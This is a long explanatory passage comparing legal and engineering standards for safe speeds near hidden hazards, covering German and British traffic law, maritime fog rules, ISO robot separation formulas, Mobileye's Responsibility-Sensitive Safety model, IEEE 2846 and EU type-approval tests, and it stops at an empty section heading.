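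The table applies the stopping-distance formula to both versions, again with a reaction time of 1 second and firm braking on a dry road.

| Sight distance | Top speed, stopping within all of it | Top speed, stopping within half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 39 km/h (24 mph) | 24 km/h (15 mph) |
| 50 m | 71 km/h (44 mph) | 46 km/h (28 mph) |
| 100 m | 108 km/h (67 mph) | 71 km/h (44 mph) |

Section 3 also sets a limit of 50 km/h when fog, snow or rain cuts visibility below 50 metres. On a wide, dry road, that limit is stricter than the sight-distance rule until visibility falls to about 29 metres. Below that, the driver has to go slower than 50 km/h to follow the sight-distance rule. The fixed limit is useful because drivers in fog cannot easily judge how far they can see, and the road is often wet.

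The same section forbids drivers from holding up traffic by driving slowly without good reason. A developer in Germany therefore cannot satisfy the code by making a vehicle crawl everywhere.

### Someone entering from the side

A sight-distance rule does not specify which area has to be clear. For the parked van described earlier, it allows 67 mph if that area is only the 100 metres of empty lane, but about 12.5 mph if it also includes the strip that a hidden child could step into.

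Ohio's courts have largely sided with the driver when a child runs out from behind a van, because the child appears suddenly. The train that hit Pokora also came from the side, and the street in front of him may have been clear for a long way.

German law has a separate rule for some side hazards. Under section 8 of the code, a driver who has to give way at a blind junction may edge forward carefully until the view opens up. In most other situations, German courts apply the principle of trust, which lets a driver who is obeying the rules assume that others will too. Kirschbaum's 1970s history of the principle describes how it displaced an "axiom of mistrust" in the early 1930s. Cardozo reasoned similarly that Pokora could take some assurance from an Illinois law that required trains to sound a bell or whistle from a quarter of a mile before the crossing.

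The principle has limits even for adults. One example is *Schadensersatz nach unfallbedingter Kollision eines Fahrzeugs mit Fußgänger* (2023), a decision of the BGH, Germany's highest civil court. Late one evening in 2014, a man ran across the road on a bridge from the driver's left, and the car hit him in the far lane. The appeal court held that the driver could trust him to stop at the centre line and did not have to react until he crossed it. The BGH disagreed. It held that a driver may rely on the principle only while the visible traffic gives no reason for doubt, and that a man who is running and shows no sign of having seen the car gives such a reason.

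The roadway was about 12.5 metres wide, and an expert put the man's speed at 12 to 18 km/h, so he took between 1.2 and 1.9 seconds to reach the centre line. A driver who began braking when the man stepped off the kerb, rather than when he reached the centre line, would have had that much longer. The BGH had to assume that the driver could see the man all along, because the appeal court had not decided whether an oncoming van blocked the view. The BGH sent the case back for a new decision.

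The principle depends on what the driver can see, so it favours the driver when the view is blocked. The driver has no sign that a hidden adult is about to do anything foolish, and so may assume that no adult will step out.

Children are the main exception. In 1980 the German government added a paragraph to section 3 requiring drivers to exclude any danger to children, older people and people who need help, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. The duty applies if the driver saw the child, would have seen the child with proper care, or had to expect children in the circumstances, according to the official reasons quoted in *Fahrverhalten von Kraftfahrern bei der Begegnung mit Kindern nach der StVO-Änderung* (Kockelke and Ahrens, 1982), a report for the federal road research institute. Public information at the time warned that 50 km/h was not a moderate speed beside full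 parking bays in a residential area.

Kockelke and Ahrens pointed out that the new paragraph named no speed. Taken literally, it might require drivers to slow to nearly 0 km/h beside a child at the kerb. They also noted the general view that legal requirements work better when they are precise. Although the paragraph is written as a rule, a driver passing a row of parked cars still has to judge how fast to go, as a British driver does.

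A road sign can remove some of that uncertainty. *Erhöhte Sorgfaltspflicht des PKW-Fahrers gegenüber Kindern bei Gefahrenzeichen* (1994), a digest from the German accident insurers' association (HVBG), summarises a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) on the sign that warns of children. Drivers who pass the sign must expect children to step out suddenly and must be ready to brake, in principle at any time of day. English judges, by contrast, have given weight to how long ago school finished. An automated driving system can read the sign or find it on a map, which is easier than estimating whether children are likely to be nearby.

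Without such a sign, courts in German-speaking countries do not always expect drivers to allow for hidden children. Austria's supreme court, the OGH (1974), held that a driver need not generally expect a child to leap out of a hedge or gateway. In a 1977 case it treated a driver differently because he knew that several children were in the farmyard he was passing. In a 1994 case the OGH said that drivers lose the right to rely on children behaving properly only if they could perceive the children, or if something specific, such as a nearby school, pointed to their presence. The child's age also matters. The DGUV, the successor to the HVBG, reports a German decision that let a driver rely on a child aged eleven and a half to behave properly.

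For a single parked van on an ordinary street, the German and Austrian approach is therefore close to the British one. The driver has to slow down if something suggests that children are near, and the van alone is often not enough. But injured pedestrians in Germany have less need to prove that the driver was careless. The BGH explained in a 2023 ruling that the keeper of a motor vehicle is in principle liable for injuries it causes even without fault, although a pedestrian's own gross carelessness can cancel that liability.

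### Ships in fog

Older international regulations required ships to go at a "moderate speed" in fog. American courts took that to mean a speed at which a ship could stop within half the distance its crew could see. As on narrow German roads, two ships may be heading straight at each other, so each needs room to stop.

The rule was clear but hard to follow. A large ship can need a mile or more to stop, so in thick fog it would have had to slow nearly to a standstill. Radar then let officers detect ships much farther away than they could see, and many kept up their speed in fog. In July 1956 the liner *Andrea Doria* was travelling at nearly 22 knots in fog off Nantucket when it collided with the *Stockholm*. Officers on each ship had seen the other on radar and misjudged where it was heading.

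The collision regulations agreed in 1972 replaced "moderate speed" with "safe speed". Under Rule 6, a ship must always go slowly enough to take effective action to avoid a collision and to stop within a distance that suits the circumstances. The officer must consider visibility, traffic, and how quickly the ship can stop and turn. An officer with radar must also consider its limitations, including that it may not detect small boats or ice until they are too close. Under Rule 7, "assumptions shall not be made on the basis of scanty information", especially from radar.

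Rule 19 is more specific. It applies when ships cannot see each other in or near fog. A powered ship must have its engines ready for immediate manoeuvre. A crew that hears another ship's fog signal from somewhere ahead must slow to the lowest speed at which their ship can still steer, and stop if necessary, unless they have established that there is no risk of collision.

The maritime rules combine a broad standard for choosing a speed with a fixed response to one warning. Engineers could design a car the same way, so that it chooses its normal speed by weighing many factors but drops to walking pace whenever it detects a ball rolling into the road or a small child near the kerb. The fixed response works only if the sensors detect the warning. Rule 6 covers ships that have had no warning, because it requires the officer to allow for what the radar may have missed.

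### When a better sensor becomes part of reasonable care

All these rules apply to whatever view the driver has, but the owner of a ship or vehicle can often buy equipment to improve that view. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed the storm forecasts that had led other tugs to take shelter.

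In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand, who later wrote the formula in *Carroll Towing*, held that the tugs' owner could not excuse the lack of radios by showing that most tug companies did not supply them. An industry's usual practice is good evidence of reasonable care, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and the courts make the final decision. A suitable receiver was cheap, reliable if maintained, and a great protection to the barges. Some owners had already fitted one, and Hand thought they were right and the others too slack.

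The same reasoning could apply to sensors on automated vehicles. A claimant might show that, for a modest price, the manufacturer could have added a camera high on the roof to see over a parked car, or a low one to see feet beneath it. The argument is strongest if a competitor already fits such a camera. It is weaker if the vehicle could have compensated for the missing camera by slowing down. The tugs could also have stayed in port, but their captains needed the forecast to know when to do so.

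Hand's reasoning has a timing problem. Four years after the storm, he wrote that a receiver "can now be got at small cost". Prices and reliability can change a lot in four years, and those of vehicle sensors have. A court should ask what the manufacturer could have bought when it designed or last updated the vehicle, not what is on sale at the time of trial.

### Choosing between a rule and a standard for a machine

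People can follow an instruction to take reasonable care because they fill in the details while driving. An automated driving system has to produce a specific speed when it passes a van that blocks its view. Its developers may write a formula for that speed, or they may train a neural network on examples of driving, which then determines the speed without an explicit rule. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* that drivers now defend their own choice of speed after an accident, whereas developers will be responsible for the speeds of entire fleets.

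A fleet may pass parked vans millions of times a year, which favors an explicit rule. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more than standards to draw up but less to apply, so they make more sense for situations that come up often. A written rule also lets outsiders check its assumptions before anyone is hurt, which is difficult with a trained network.

Cardozo's objection is weaker here than it was in 1934, but it still applies. Developers can base their rules on experience from driving logs and simulations. They can also add conditions that no human driver would remember, such as a different speed for each width of gap between parked cars. But children rarely run out from behind vans, so developers have the least experience of the cases where the rule matters most. The software must also recognise each added condition correctly. Developers can reduce the first problem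 by studying near misses as well as injuries, and the second by having the vehicle slow down when the software cannot determine which condition applies.

Following a fixed rule would not protect the developer in court. American courts generally treat obedience to a safety law as evidence of care but not proof, and English judges treat the Highway Code in much the same way. A vehicle that applied rule 126 only to the lane ahead could have passed the parked bus in *Toropdar* at 27.5 mph, and the judge found the driver negligent for driving at that speed.

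## Factory robots that slow down as people approach

Engineers who install factory robots have written down in advance how a machine should behave when a person may be in danger, much as Holmes tried to do for drivers at railway crossings. In a common method called speed and separation monitoring, a robot slows down as a person comes closer and stops before that person could reach it. A formula sets the distances. Such a rule suits a factory better than a road, largely because the factory's owner decides what can block a sensor's view.

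### How the robot chooses its speed

*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a simple version with three areas around the robot. The robot runs at full speed while the person is in the green area, slows down when they enter the yellow one and stops when they enter the red one.

In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at its normal speed while the warning field is empty. Once somebody enters it, the robot slows steadily as they get closer, reaching half speed when they are halfway between the two boundaries. It stops if anyone enters the protective field.

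The protective field has to be large enough for the robot to stop before the person gets to it. The formula for that distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from ISO (2016), the international federation of national standards bodies. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* writes it as:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Suppose a robot arm is moving towards a worker at 1 m/s while the worker walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the standard assumption for walking speed. The arm's sensor and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds.

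| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Sr | How far the robot moves before it starts braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Ss | How far the robot moves while braking | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 m |
| C | Intrusion distance: how far a hand or arm can get past the sensor before it registers | see below | 0.21 m |
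| Zd | Possible error in the person's measured position | assumed | 0.10 m |
| Zr | Possible error in the robot's own position | assumed | 0.01 m |
| Sp | Protective distance | sum | 1.21 m |

The worker's walking accounts for more than half of the total. The earlier calculation for a car left out this term because it treated the child as standing still after stepping out.

The intrusion distance depends on how fine the sensor is. A light curtain is a row of light beams that stops a machine when something interrupts them. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives its intrusion distance as 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects objects of 40 millimetres might miss a hand slipping between the beams, so the designer adds an intrusion distance of 208 millimetres.

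*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a much shorter distance, 0.236 metres, for the UR10e, an arm designed to work near people. That figure excludes any allowance for intrusion or for error in the person's position. The calculation assumes a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, which covers two cycles of the arm's controller but leaves no time for a sensor to detect anyone. The braking figures also don't fit the arm's top speed of 5 m/s. An arm that braked steadily from that speed in the stated 0.1 seconds would travel 250 millimetres, not the stated 50. To stop within 50 millimetres in that time, it would have to start at about 1 m/s.

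Sensor delay greatly increases the distance the robot must keep from a person. In the first example, each extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres, because the worker and the arm both keep moving. An error in measuring the person's position adds only the length of the error.

| Change to the example | Protective distance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.21 m |
| Position error of 0.3 m instead of 0.1 m | 1.41 m |
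| Reaction time of 0.3 s instead of 0.1 s | 1.73 m |
| Both | 1.93 m |

Engineers can also solve the formula for speed, as they can for a car with a known sight distance. With the same braking rate, the arm could move at about 0.5 m/s towards a worker 80 centimetres away, and would have to have stopped by the time the worker was 48 centimetres away.

### Where the walking speed comes from

The figure of 1.6 m/s, about 3.6 mph, comes from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place light curtains and other safeguards, last updated in 2024. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, lists the standard's speeds as 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. ISO (2024) describes these speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". Cardozo thought *Goodman* lacked this kind of support. ISO also notes in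 the standard that some people will move faster.

Most of ISO/TS 15066 is now part of ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots, which ISO (2025) revised in February 2025. The revised standard has a clause on speed and separation monitoring and a mandatory annex on the separation distance. The 2016 edition of ISO/TS 15066 is still in print, although ISO has listed it for revision since June 2025. The revised ISO 10218-2 cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 by date, so the 2024 changes to ISO 13855 do not automatically apply to robot installations.

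The revised standard also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because ISO holds that designers can verify only a whole application as collaborative. That makes sense for hidden hazards, since the same arm may be safe in one part of a factory and dangerous in another, where a rack hides the way in.

### People the sensors cannot see

The formula has no term for a person the sensors have not detected. If a stack of pallets hides a worker, the system has no distance to measure and the robot keeps running at normal speed. Designers therefore try to make sure nobody can get near the robot undetected.

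The usual solution in industry, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), is to surround the robot's workspace with a light curtain that stops the robot when someone crosses it. Fences can close off the sides that nobody needs to use. The sensors then have to cover only the boundary, so an occlusion in the middle matters much less.

Once a person has walked through the light curtain, its beams are clear again, and a colleague could restart the robot with someone inside. Wherever a whole person can get in, the ISO standard requires extra protection against an unexpected restart. It also requires the restart button to be placed where someone inside cannot reach it through the curtain.

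Designers must also check whether a person could reach over, through, around or under the detection field, and use the largest resulting distance. The 2024 edition separately covers an "indirect approach", where people have to walk round an obstacle to reach the danger. The detour gives the machine more time to stop, but a tall obstacle may also hide the person from a sensor on the other side.

Robots that work closer to people need sensors that track those people inside the workspace. *A General Safety Framework* reports that some research systems let a robot keep working when a person is only about 0.2 metres away, provided that sensors measure the person's position continuously. This is hard when the robot's own arm can block the view. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) notes that occlusions and surrounding structures make laser-scanner measurements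 less reliable in tight shared spaces. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) assumes that exactly one person is present throughout, which excludes a second worker walking in from behind a cabinet, and leaves people entering and leaving to future work.

*Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that robot controllers typically assume full visibility, and presents a system designed for partly hidden scenes. The system first removes the robot and its tool from a cloud of measured 3D points. A learned model then predicts collisions, taking the hidden areas into account, and a second learned program steers the arm away. In simulated and real tests, the system avoided moving obstacles better than two established methods and produced each avoidance movement in under 10 milliseconds. It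 needed about 60 per cent less computation than a leading planner that runs on a graphics processor. A shorter reaction time reduces the protective distance, but these figures do not measure how often the system would miss a person who had been out of view all along.

Better sensor placement can shrink the hidden areas. *Robot Safety Monitoring using Programmable Light Curtains* (2024) describes adjustable sensors that project a close-fitting envelope around a moving robot and detect anything that enters it. An algorithm chooses the sensor positions that keep as much of the robots as possible in view. The researchers tried the system on a manufacturing testbed with four robot arms.

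### Blind corners for driverless trucks

A driverless warehouse truck has a harder problem than a fixed arm because its blind areas change as it moves. ISO 3691-4 is the safety standard for these trucks. According to *ISO 3691-4:2023 Driverless Industrial Trucks*, a summary by the American standards institute ANSI, the brakes should be able to stop a truck within the range at which it detects people. This resembles rule 126 of the Highway Code and has the same weakness when a worker is about to step out from behind a rack.

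The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 includes a calculation for moving machines when nobody knows which direction a person will come from. According to Pilz, the designer adds the distance the machine travels to the distance the person walks. For example, a truck moving at 1.5 m/s that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1.5 m/s² takes 1.2 seconds and 1.05 metres to stop. A person walking towards it covers 1.92 metres in that time, so the truck has to detect them nearly 3 metres away, before any allowance for reach or measurement error. If a rack hides people until they are 1 metre away, the truck has to slow to about 0.5 m/s before it reaches the corner.

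Robots lose time when they slow at every corner or for every person in sight. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) considers a rule that halves a warehouse robot's speed whenever a person is between two set distances away. If the outer distance is too large, the robot slows for people who are in no danger, and deliveries in a busy warehouse fall behind. The rule also applies only when the robot has detected someone, so a designer who wants the robot to slow for a blind corner has to add a separate instruction.

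Alternatively, a warehouse manager might shorten a rack at the corner, fence off a walkway or send the trucks another way. The final draft of the 2023 edition of ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023) states that the condition of the operating area significantly affects safety, and includes a mandatory annex on preparing it.

A walking robot complicates the calculation further. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* applies the 1.6 m/s assumption to a humanoid robot working behind a light curtain. The robot may walk towards the curtain while a person approaches from the other side, so the designer has to add the two speeds. The robot's stopping time depends on how it keeps its balance and where it is in its stride, and the researchers could set a limit only by using the longest stopping time they had measured.

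### Why a street is harder

A factory owner can move a stack of pallets that blocks a sensor's view, or put a scanner behind it, whereas a driver cannot move a stranger's van. The owner also controls who comes in. The ISO 10218 series is written for workplaces where the public is excluded or restricted and the people near the robots are working adults. An employer can train them and discipline anyone who climbs over a fence.

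A stopped robot arm is usually harmless, and stopping it mainly means lost production. In the Hand formula's terms, the burden falls mostly on the business that profits from the robot, whereas a car that stopped beside every parked van would hold up everyone behind it. The business can try to reduce its burden. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes tracking where people stand in a workspace, then adjusting the safety fields and comparing each new layout with the old one on cost, working time and floor space.

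Factory designers can also plan for some contact between robots and people. The system in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* relies partly on the arm's built-in ability to stop when it hits something, and on a layout that keeps people's heads mostly out of the arm's reach. In a car moving at 30 mph, a sensor that detects impact would respond too late to help the pedestrian.

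The formula is stricter than traffic law in one respect. It assumes that the worker will walk straight at the robot without noticing it or stepping aside, whereas the German principle of trust lets a driver assume that other adults will behave sensibly. But the formula allows only for walking, and ISO states that ISO 13855 does not cover running, jumping or falling.

If the worker in the first example ran at 4 m/s, about as fast as the man in the German bridge case, the protective distance would rise from 1.21 metres to 2.17 metres. A robot set up for the shorter distance could still be moving when the worker reached it. An employer can forbid running and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the chosen precautions. Drivers can't treat a child running out from behind a van as residual risk, because that is the danger they are supposed to allow for.

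ISO 13855 also covers only people aged 14 and over. Researchers in Braunschweig have applied its walking speed of 1.6 m/s to street traffic, but eight of the nine young pedestrians in the table of British cases were under 14.

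## Mobileye's blame formula and the standards for assumed behaviour

The factory formula allows for a worker who walks straight at the robot. A car that allowed for everything a hidden person might do would hardly move, so a similar formula for the street has to leave out some behaviour. In 2017 researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems, proposed a way to decide what the car may ignore, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

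In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua defined when a car is to blame for a crash, and set out to program cars that are never to blame. They wanted a test of safety that did not depend on counting crashes. They estimated the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and thought the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about a billion hours, or some 30 billion miles, and the developer would have to start again after every software change.

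### Danger that begins before anyone can see it

RSS starts with a safe following distance. A car is far enough behind another if it can still avoid a collision when the car in front brakes as hard as possible. If the rear car is travelling at speed v and the front car at speed u, the gap must be at least:

v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, b is the minimum braking it will then apply, and B is the front car's maximum braking. If the object ahead is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, this becomes the ordinary stopping-distance formula. RSS has a similar safe distance for sideways movement. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, a 2018 guide to the model, leaves the parameter values to industry, standards bodies and regulators.

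The treatment of occlusion needs four more terms:

- Dangerous situation: two road users are closer than the safe distance both lengthways and sideways.
- Blame time (t_b): the moment when the situation became dangerous. The revised paper of 2018 mostly calls this the "danger threshold time".
- Exposure time (t_e): the first moment at which nothing blocks the line of sight between them.
- Unreasonable speed: an average speed between t_b and t_e that falls outside the range set for that place. In practice this usually means a speed above an upper limit, v_limit.

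On an open road, t_e comes before t_b, so a car can see the other road user and respond in time. When a building blocks the view, t_b can come first, and the car may already be in a dangerous situation when the other road user comes into view.

Exposure time depends only on geometry. For a human driver, Mobileye counts from when the driver could have seen the object, even if the driver saw it later. This definition would make no allowance for the driver in *Richardson v Butcher*, who looked late, or for software that takes half a second to recognise a child already in the camera's view.

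### A car hidden behind a building

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the example of a yellow car joining a main road from beside a building that hides approaching traffic. However far the yellow car's driver can see, a red car just out of view could be going fast enough to hit it. If the yellow car had to allow for any possible speed, it could never pull out.

RSS solves this by letting the yellow car assume that the red car is going no faster than v_limit, a speed based on the posted limit, road conditions and who has priority, plus a margin. On a street with a 30 km/h limit, v_limit might be 40 km/h. A car at that speed needs about 21 metres to stop, given a reaction time of 1 second and firm braking, so the yellow car may enter the lane once it can see 21 metres of empty road. Until then it has to creep forward, or stay further from the building to get a better view. German drivers do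 much the same when they edge out of a blind junction under section 8 of the traffic code.

If the red car is actually doing 60 km/h, it will still be going about 54 km/h when it reaches the yellow car. Under RSS, the red car is to blame for driving at an unreasonable speed, but that doesn't make the people in the yellow car any safer.

The model also covers hidden vehicles that might move sideways. A car passing a parked bus may assume that no vehicle hidden by the bus is swerving quickly into its lane, so the car does not have to slow down much.

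On a motorway, the car in front can also hide a stationary car, then swerve round it at the last moment. At 30 m/s, a following car that reacts instantly and brakes very hard, at 10 m/s², still needs 45 metres to stop, and drivers commonly leave less. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the following car assume that the car in front is responding properly to whatever lies ahead of it. If that assumption is wrong and the following car hits the stationary one, they accept that there may be nobody clearly responsible. The driver who swerved behaved badly but was not in the collision.

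### A child hidden behind a parked car

Mobileye rejects the precaution of driving slowly enough to stop for a child who runs out from behind any parked car. In its example, a child chasing a ball at 10 km/h comes into the camera's view when the car is 0.3 metres short of the child's path. To stop in time, the car would have to be going slower than 1 m/s, even 5 metres to the side of the parked cars. The company calls driving that slowly "too defensive" and unlike normal human behaviour.

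The example is more extreme than it needs to be. It assumes the running child needs about 15 metres to stop, but the guide's values for a pedestrian (a half-second delay, with acceleration and braking of 2 m/s²) give about 5 metres. The calculation also ignores timing. A child running at 10 km/h takes 1.8 seconds to cover 5 metres, and by then a car doing 20 km/h would have travelled 10 metres and gone past. The problem is real when a car passes within about a metre of parked vehicles, which is common on narrow streets.

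In place of the rejected precaution, the guide sets conditions for deciding who was responsible after a crash. The car must not have been driving unreasonably fast for the speed limit, weather and obstructions. It is then free of blame if it also meets both of these:

- Braking condition: it did not accelerate during the response time that began at exposure, and then braked until it stopped or hit the pedestrian.
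- Speed condition: its average speed from exposure to impact was lower than the pedestrian's average speed over the same period.

Both averages cover the same period, so the car meets the speed condition only if it travelled a shorter distance than the pedestrian. If a child appears 12 metres ahead and runs 2 metres before the car hits them, the car is to blame however hard it braked.

The condition also limits how fast the car can have been going before anyone appeared. A car that brakes steadily to a halt averages half its starting speed, so even with instant reactions, its starting speed can be at most twice the pedestrian's speed. Any reaction time lowers that limit. The table shows the highest starting speeds that could satisfy the condition with braking of 6.5 m/s², in the most favourable case for the car, where it has almost stopped when it hits the pedestrian.

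| Pedestrian's average speed | Car's top starting speed, 1 s reaction | Car's top starting speed, 0.2 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 5.5 km/h | 7 km/h |
| 5.8 km/h (1.6 m/s) | 6.5 km/h | 8.5 km/h |
| 10 km/h | 12 km/h | 16 km/h |

Graubohm and colleagues, the Braunschweig researchers, raised this objection in 2023. They noted that, for pedestrians walking at usual speeds, RSS may require a car to drive slower than 10 km/h near an occlusion before any pedestrian appears. They found this hard to reconcile with Mobileye's complaint that worst-case assumptions make cars too defensive. They also criticised RSS's creators for not disclosing the assumptions behind the conditions or how they assessed the residual risk.

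The speed condition also has odd results. The faster a child runs out, the faster the car may have been going without being blamed. Mobileye justifies this by saying that common sense blames the pedestrian if the car is much slower, and that the injury should not be severe if both are slow. But common sense does not usually blame a five-year-old for running, and British courts make allowance for a child's age. A child who steps out and freezes has an average speed close to zero, so the car can avoid blame only by stopping before it reaches the child. The car cannot know in advance how a hidden child will move, so it still has to plan for the worst case.

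Mobileye promises that a car following RSS will never cause an accident. Near parked vehicles, that promise could hold only if the car drove slowly enough to meet the conditions. Mobileye could reply that the conditions only settle responsibility after a crash and do not limit a car's speed, but its own promise makes that reply weak.

In the 2018 revision of the original paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid the difficulty differently, by treating a hidden pedestrian like the vehicle behind the bus and letting the car assume that the pedestrian will not enter its path. Under the much stricter 2017 version, the car was always to blame unless it had stopped, it had touched the pedestrian with its side while barely moving sideways, or the pedestrian was running faster than a set limit. The three documents differ on the case of a child who runs out at 10 km/h, 12 metres ahead of a car doing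 30 mph within the speed limit.

| Document | Is the car to blame? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2017 | Yes | The car was moving, and 10 km/h is an ordinary running speed for a child |
| Revised paper, 2018 | No, if it responds properly once the child is visible | It may assume that a hidden pedestrian will stay out of its path |
| Mobileye's guide, 2018 | Yes | The car travels 12 metres while the child runs about 2.5 |

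### Avoiding blame and avoiding risk

Graubohm and colleagues argue more broadly that the main purpose of RSS is to exclude responsibility, not to show that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Assessing that risk requires estimates of how often children run out, how often the car will hit them and how badly they will be hurt, which RSS does not require. If children ran out in front of a fleet ten times in a year and the cars hit all ten, the fleet could still be blameless in every case under the revised paper.

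Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions can happen if all road users follow the rules of RSS. The proof is of little help when a child may be hidden behind a parked van, because the child is also a road user and may not follow the rules.

Mobileye argues that the public should give weight to a finding that a car is blameless under RSS, because the model will never clear an automated vehicle that human judgment would blame. The British cases do not support this. In one of the guide's examples, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. Under the revised paper, the car may drive at a normal speed without taking the pedestrian into account. In *Gadsby*, on similar facts, the judge required the driver to look out for children and keep to 20 mph or less.

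The guide's speed condition errs in the other direction. The driver in *Kite v Nolan*, whom the Court of Appeal cleared, would be to blame under it. The car was doing about 15 mph when the boy came into view, 2.6 metres ahead by the earlier estimate. It would have covered that distance in 0.4 seconds, in which time a boy running at 10 km/h would have covered about 1.1 metres.

v_limit can depend on obstructions as well as the posted limit, so a well-chosen value could bring the results of both documents closer to the courts' decisions. A lower v_limit beside a parked bus near a school would put the driver in *Toropdar* at fault. But choosing that number is the same problem judges face when they decide what speed was reasonable, and RSS supplies no method for it.

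### A standard that lists assumptions without values

In April 2022 the IEEE, an international engineering association, issued IEEE 2846, a standard for automated vehicles. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) describes the standard's minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable behaviors of other road users". Developers must consider these assumptions for each scenario in the standard when they build a safety model such as RSS.

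The standard specifies what developers must consider, such as how fast another road user might move, but lets them choose the values. One developer might assume that a hidden child walks at 5 km/h and another that the child runs at 10 km/h, and their cars would pass the same van at very different speeds. Outsiders can at least check the assumption, because it is written down. The working group also published a review of research on how road users move, which gives developers some evidence for their choices.

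According to the IEEE working group's web page, *WG*, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction. It therefore applies to a child hidden behind a van, but not to one whom the camera records and the software misclassifies. The group also states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

The IEEE has since added a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, in April 2025 and an amendment, IEEE 2846a, in May 2026. IEEE (2024) says the recommended practice covers ways to find suitable values for a given situation, update them as the situation develops and check them against the safety model's output. IEEE (2026) says the amendment adds scenarios and types of road user, and that the approved draft was on sale before formal publication in the summer.

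Courts also use the phrase "reasonably foreseeable", but here the working group applies it. Its eight active voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, and regulators attend only occasionally, as observers. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, an American court could still find that the whole industry had assumed too little.

### European tests of a pedestrian who appears suddenly

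In type approval, an authority certifies a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. In August 2022 the European Commission (2022) adopted Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which sets the technical requirements for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles.

One provision comes close to requiring anticipation. It calls for "risk minimising behaviour when critical situations could become imminent", and gives obstructed pedestrians and cyclists as an example. Graubohm and colleagues note that the regulation does not describe this behaviour further, so it does not give developers a speed for passing a van.

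The numerical provisions apply once a pedestrian is crossing. The vehicle must avoid a collision if the pedestrian leaves it at least a minimum time-to-collision, which is the time until impact if nobody changes speed or direction. That minimum rises with the vehicle's speed, which makes sense because a faster vehicle needs more warning. With a 1-second reaction and firm braking, a car needs about 1.6 seconds of warning at 30 km/h and 2.1 seconds at 50 km/h. But the rising minimum also means that a faster vehicle is required to avoid fewer collisions.

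When a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction, the regulation requires the vehicle to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. Graubohm and colleagues think this is physically impossible in some cases, and the arithmetic supports them. Starting from 50 km/h, a vehicle that reacts in a fifth of a second and brakes firmly needs about 12 metres to lose 20 km/h, so it cannot meet the requirement if a child steps out 5 metres ahead.

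A vehicle also gains little under this figure by slowing down early. One that approaches at 50 km/h and hits the child at 30 km/h meets it, while one that approaches at 30 km/h and hits the child at 15 km/h does not, on a literal reading, even though the second child is likely to be much less badly hurt.

Graubohm and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the regulation's tests included pedestrians walking at 5 km/h but no child emerging from behind an obstacle. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, did include that scenario in its 2021 protocol. A child-sized dummy moves out from behind a large parked vehicle at 5 km/h, though even young children can run twice that fast. The car approaches at a set speed, passing 1 metre from the parked vehicle, and the rating depends on whether the car's automatic emergency braking prevents a collision at various speeds. The Insurance Institute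 for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, runs a very similar test.

The carmakers' international association, OICA, noticed in 2019 that the test would be awkward to use on an automated vehicle, which might not hold a set speed. Testers would have to match the dummy's movement to the vehicle's actual speed, or the two might never meet. A careful driver should slow for the obstruction before the dummy moves, but in this test a vehicle that does so creates a synchronisation problem. A good score shows that the car brakes promptly for a child it can see, but is poor evidence of how fast it would pass a van when nobody is visible.

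### The new United Nations rules

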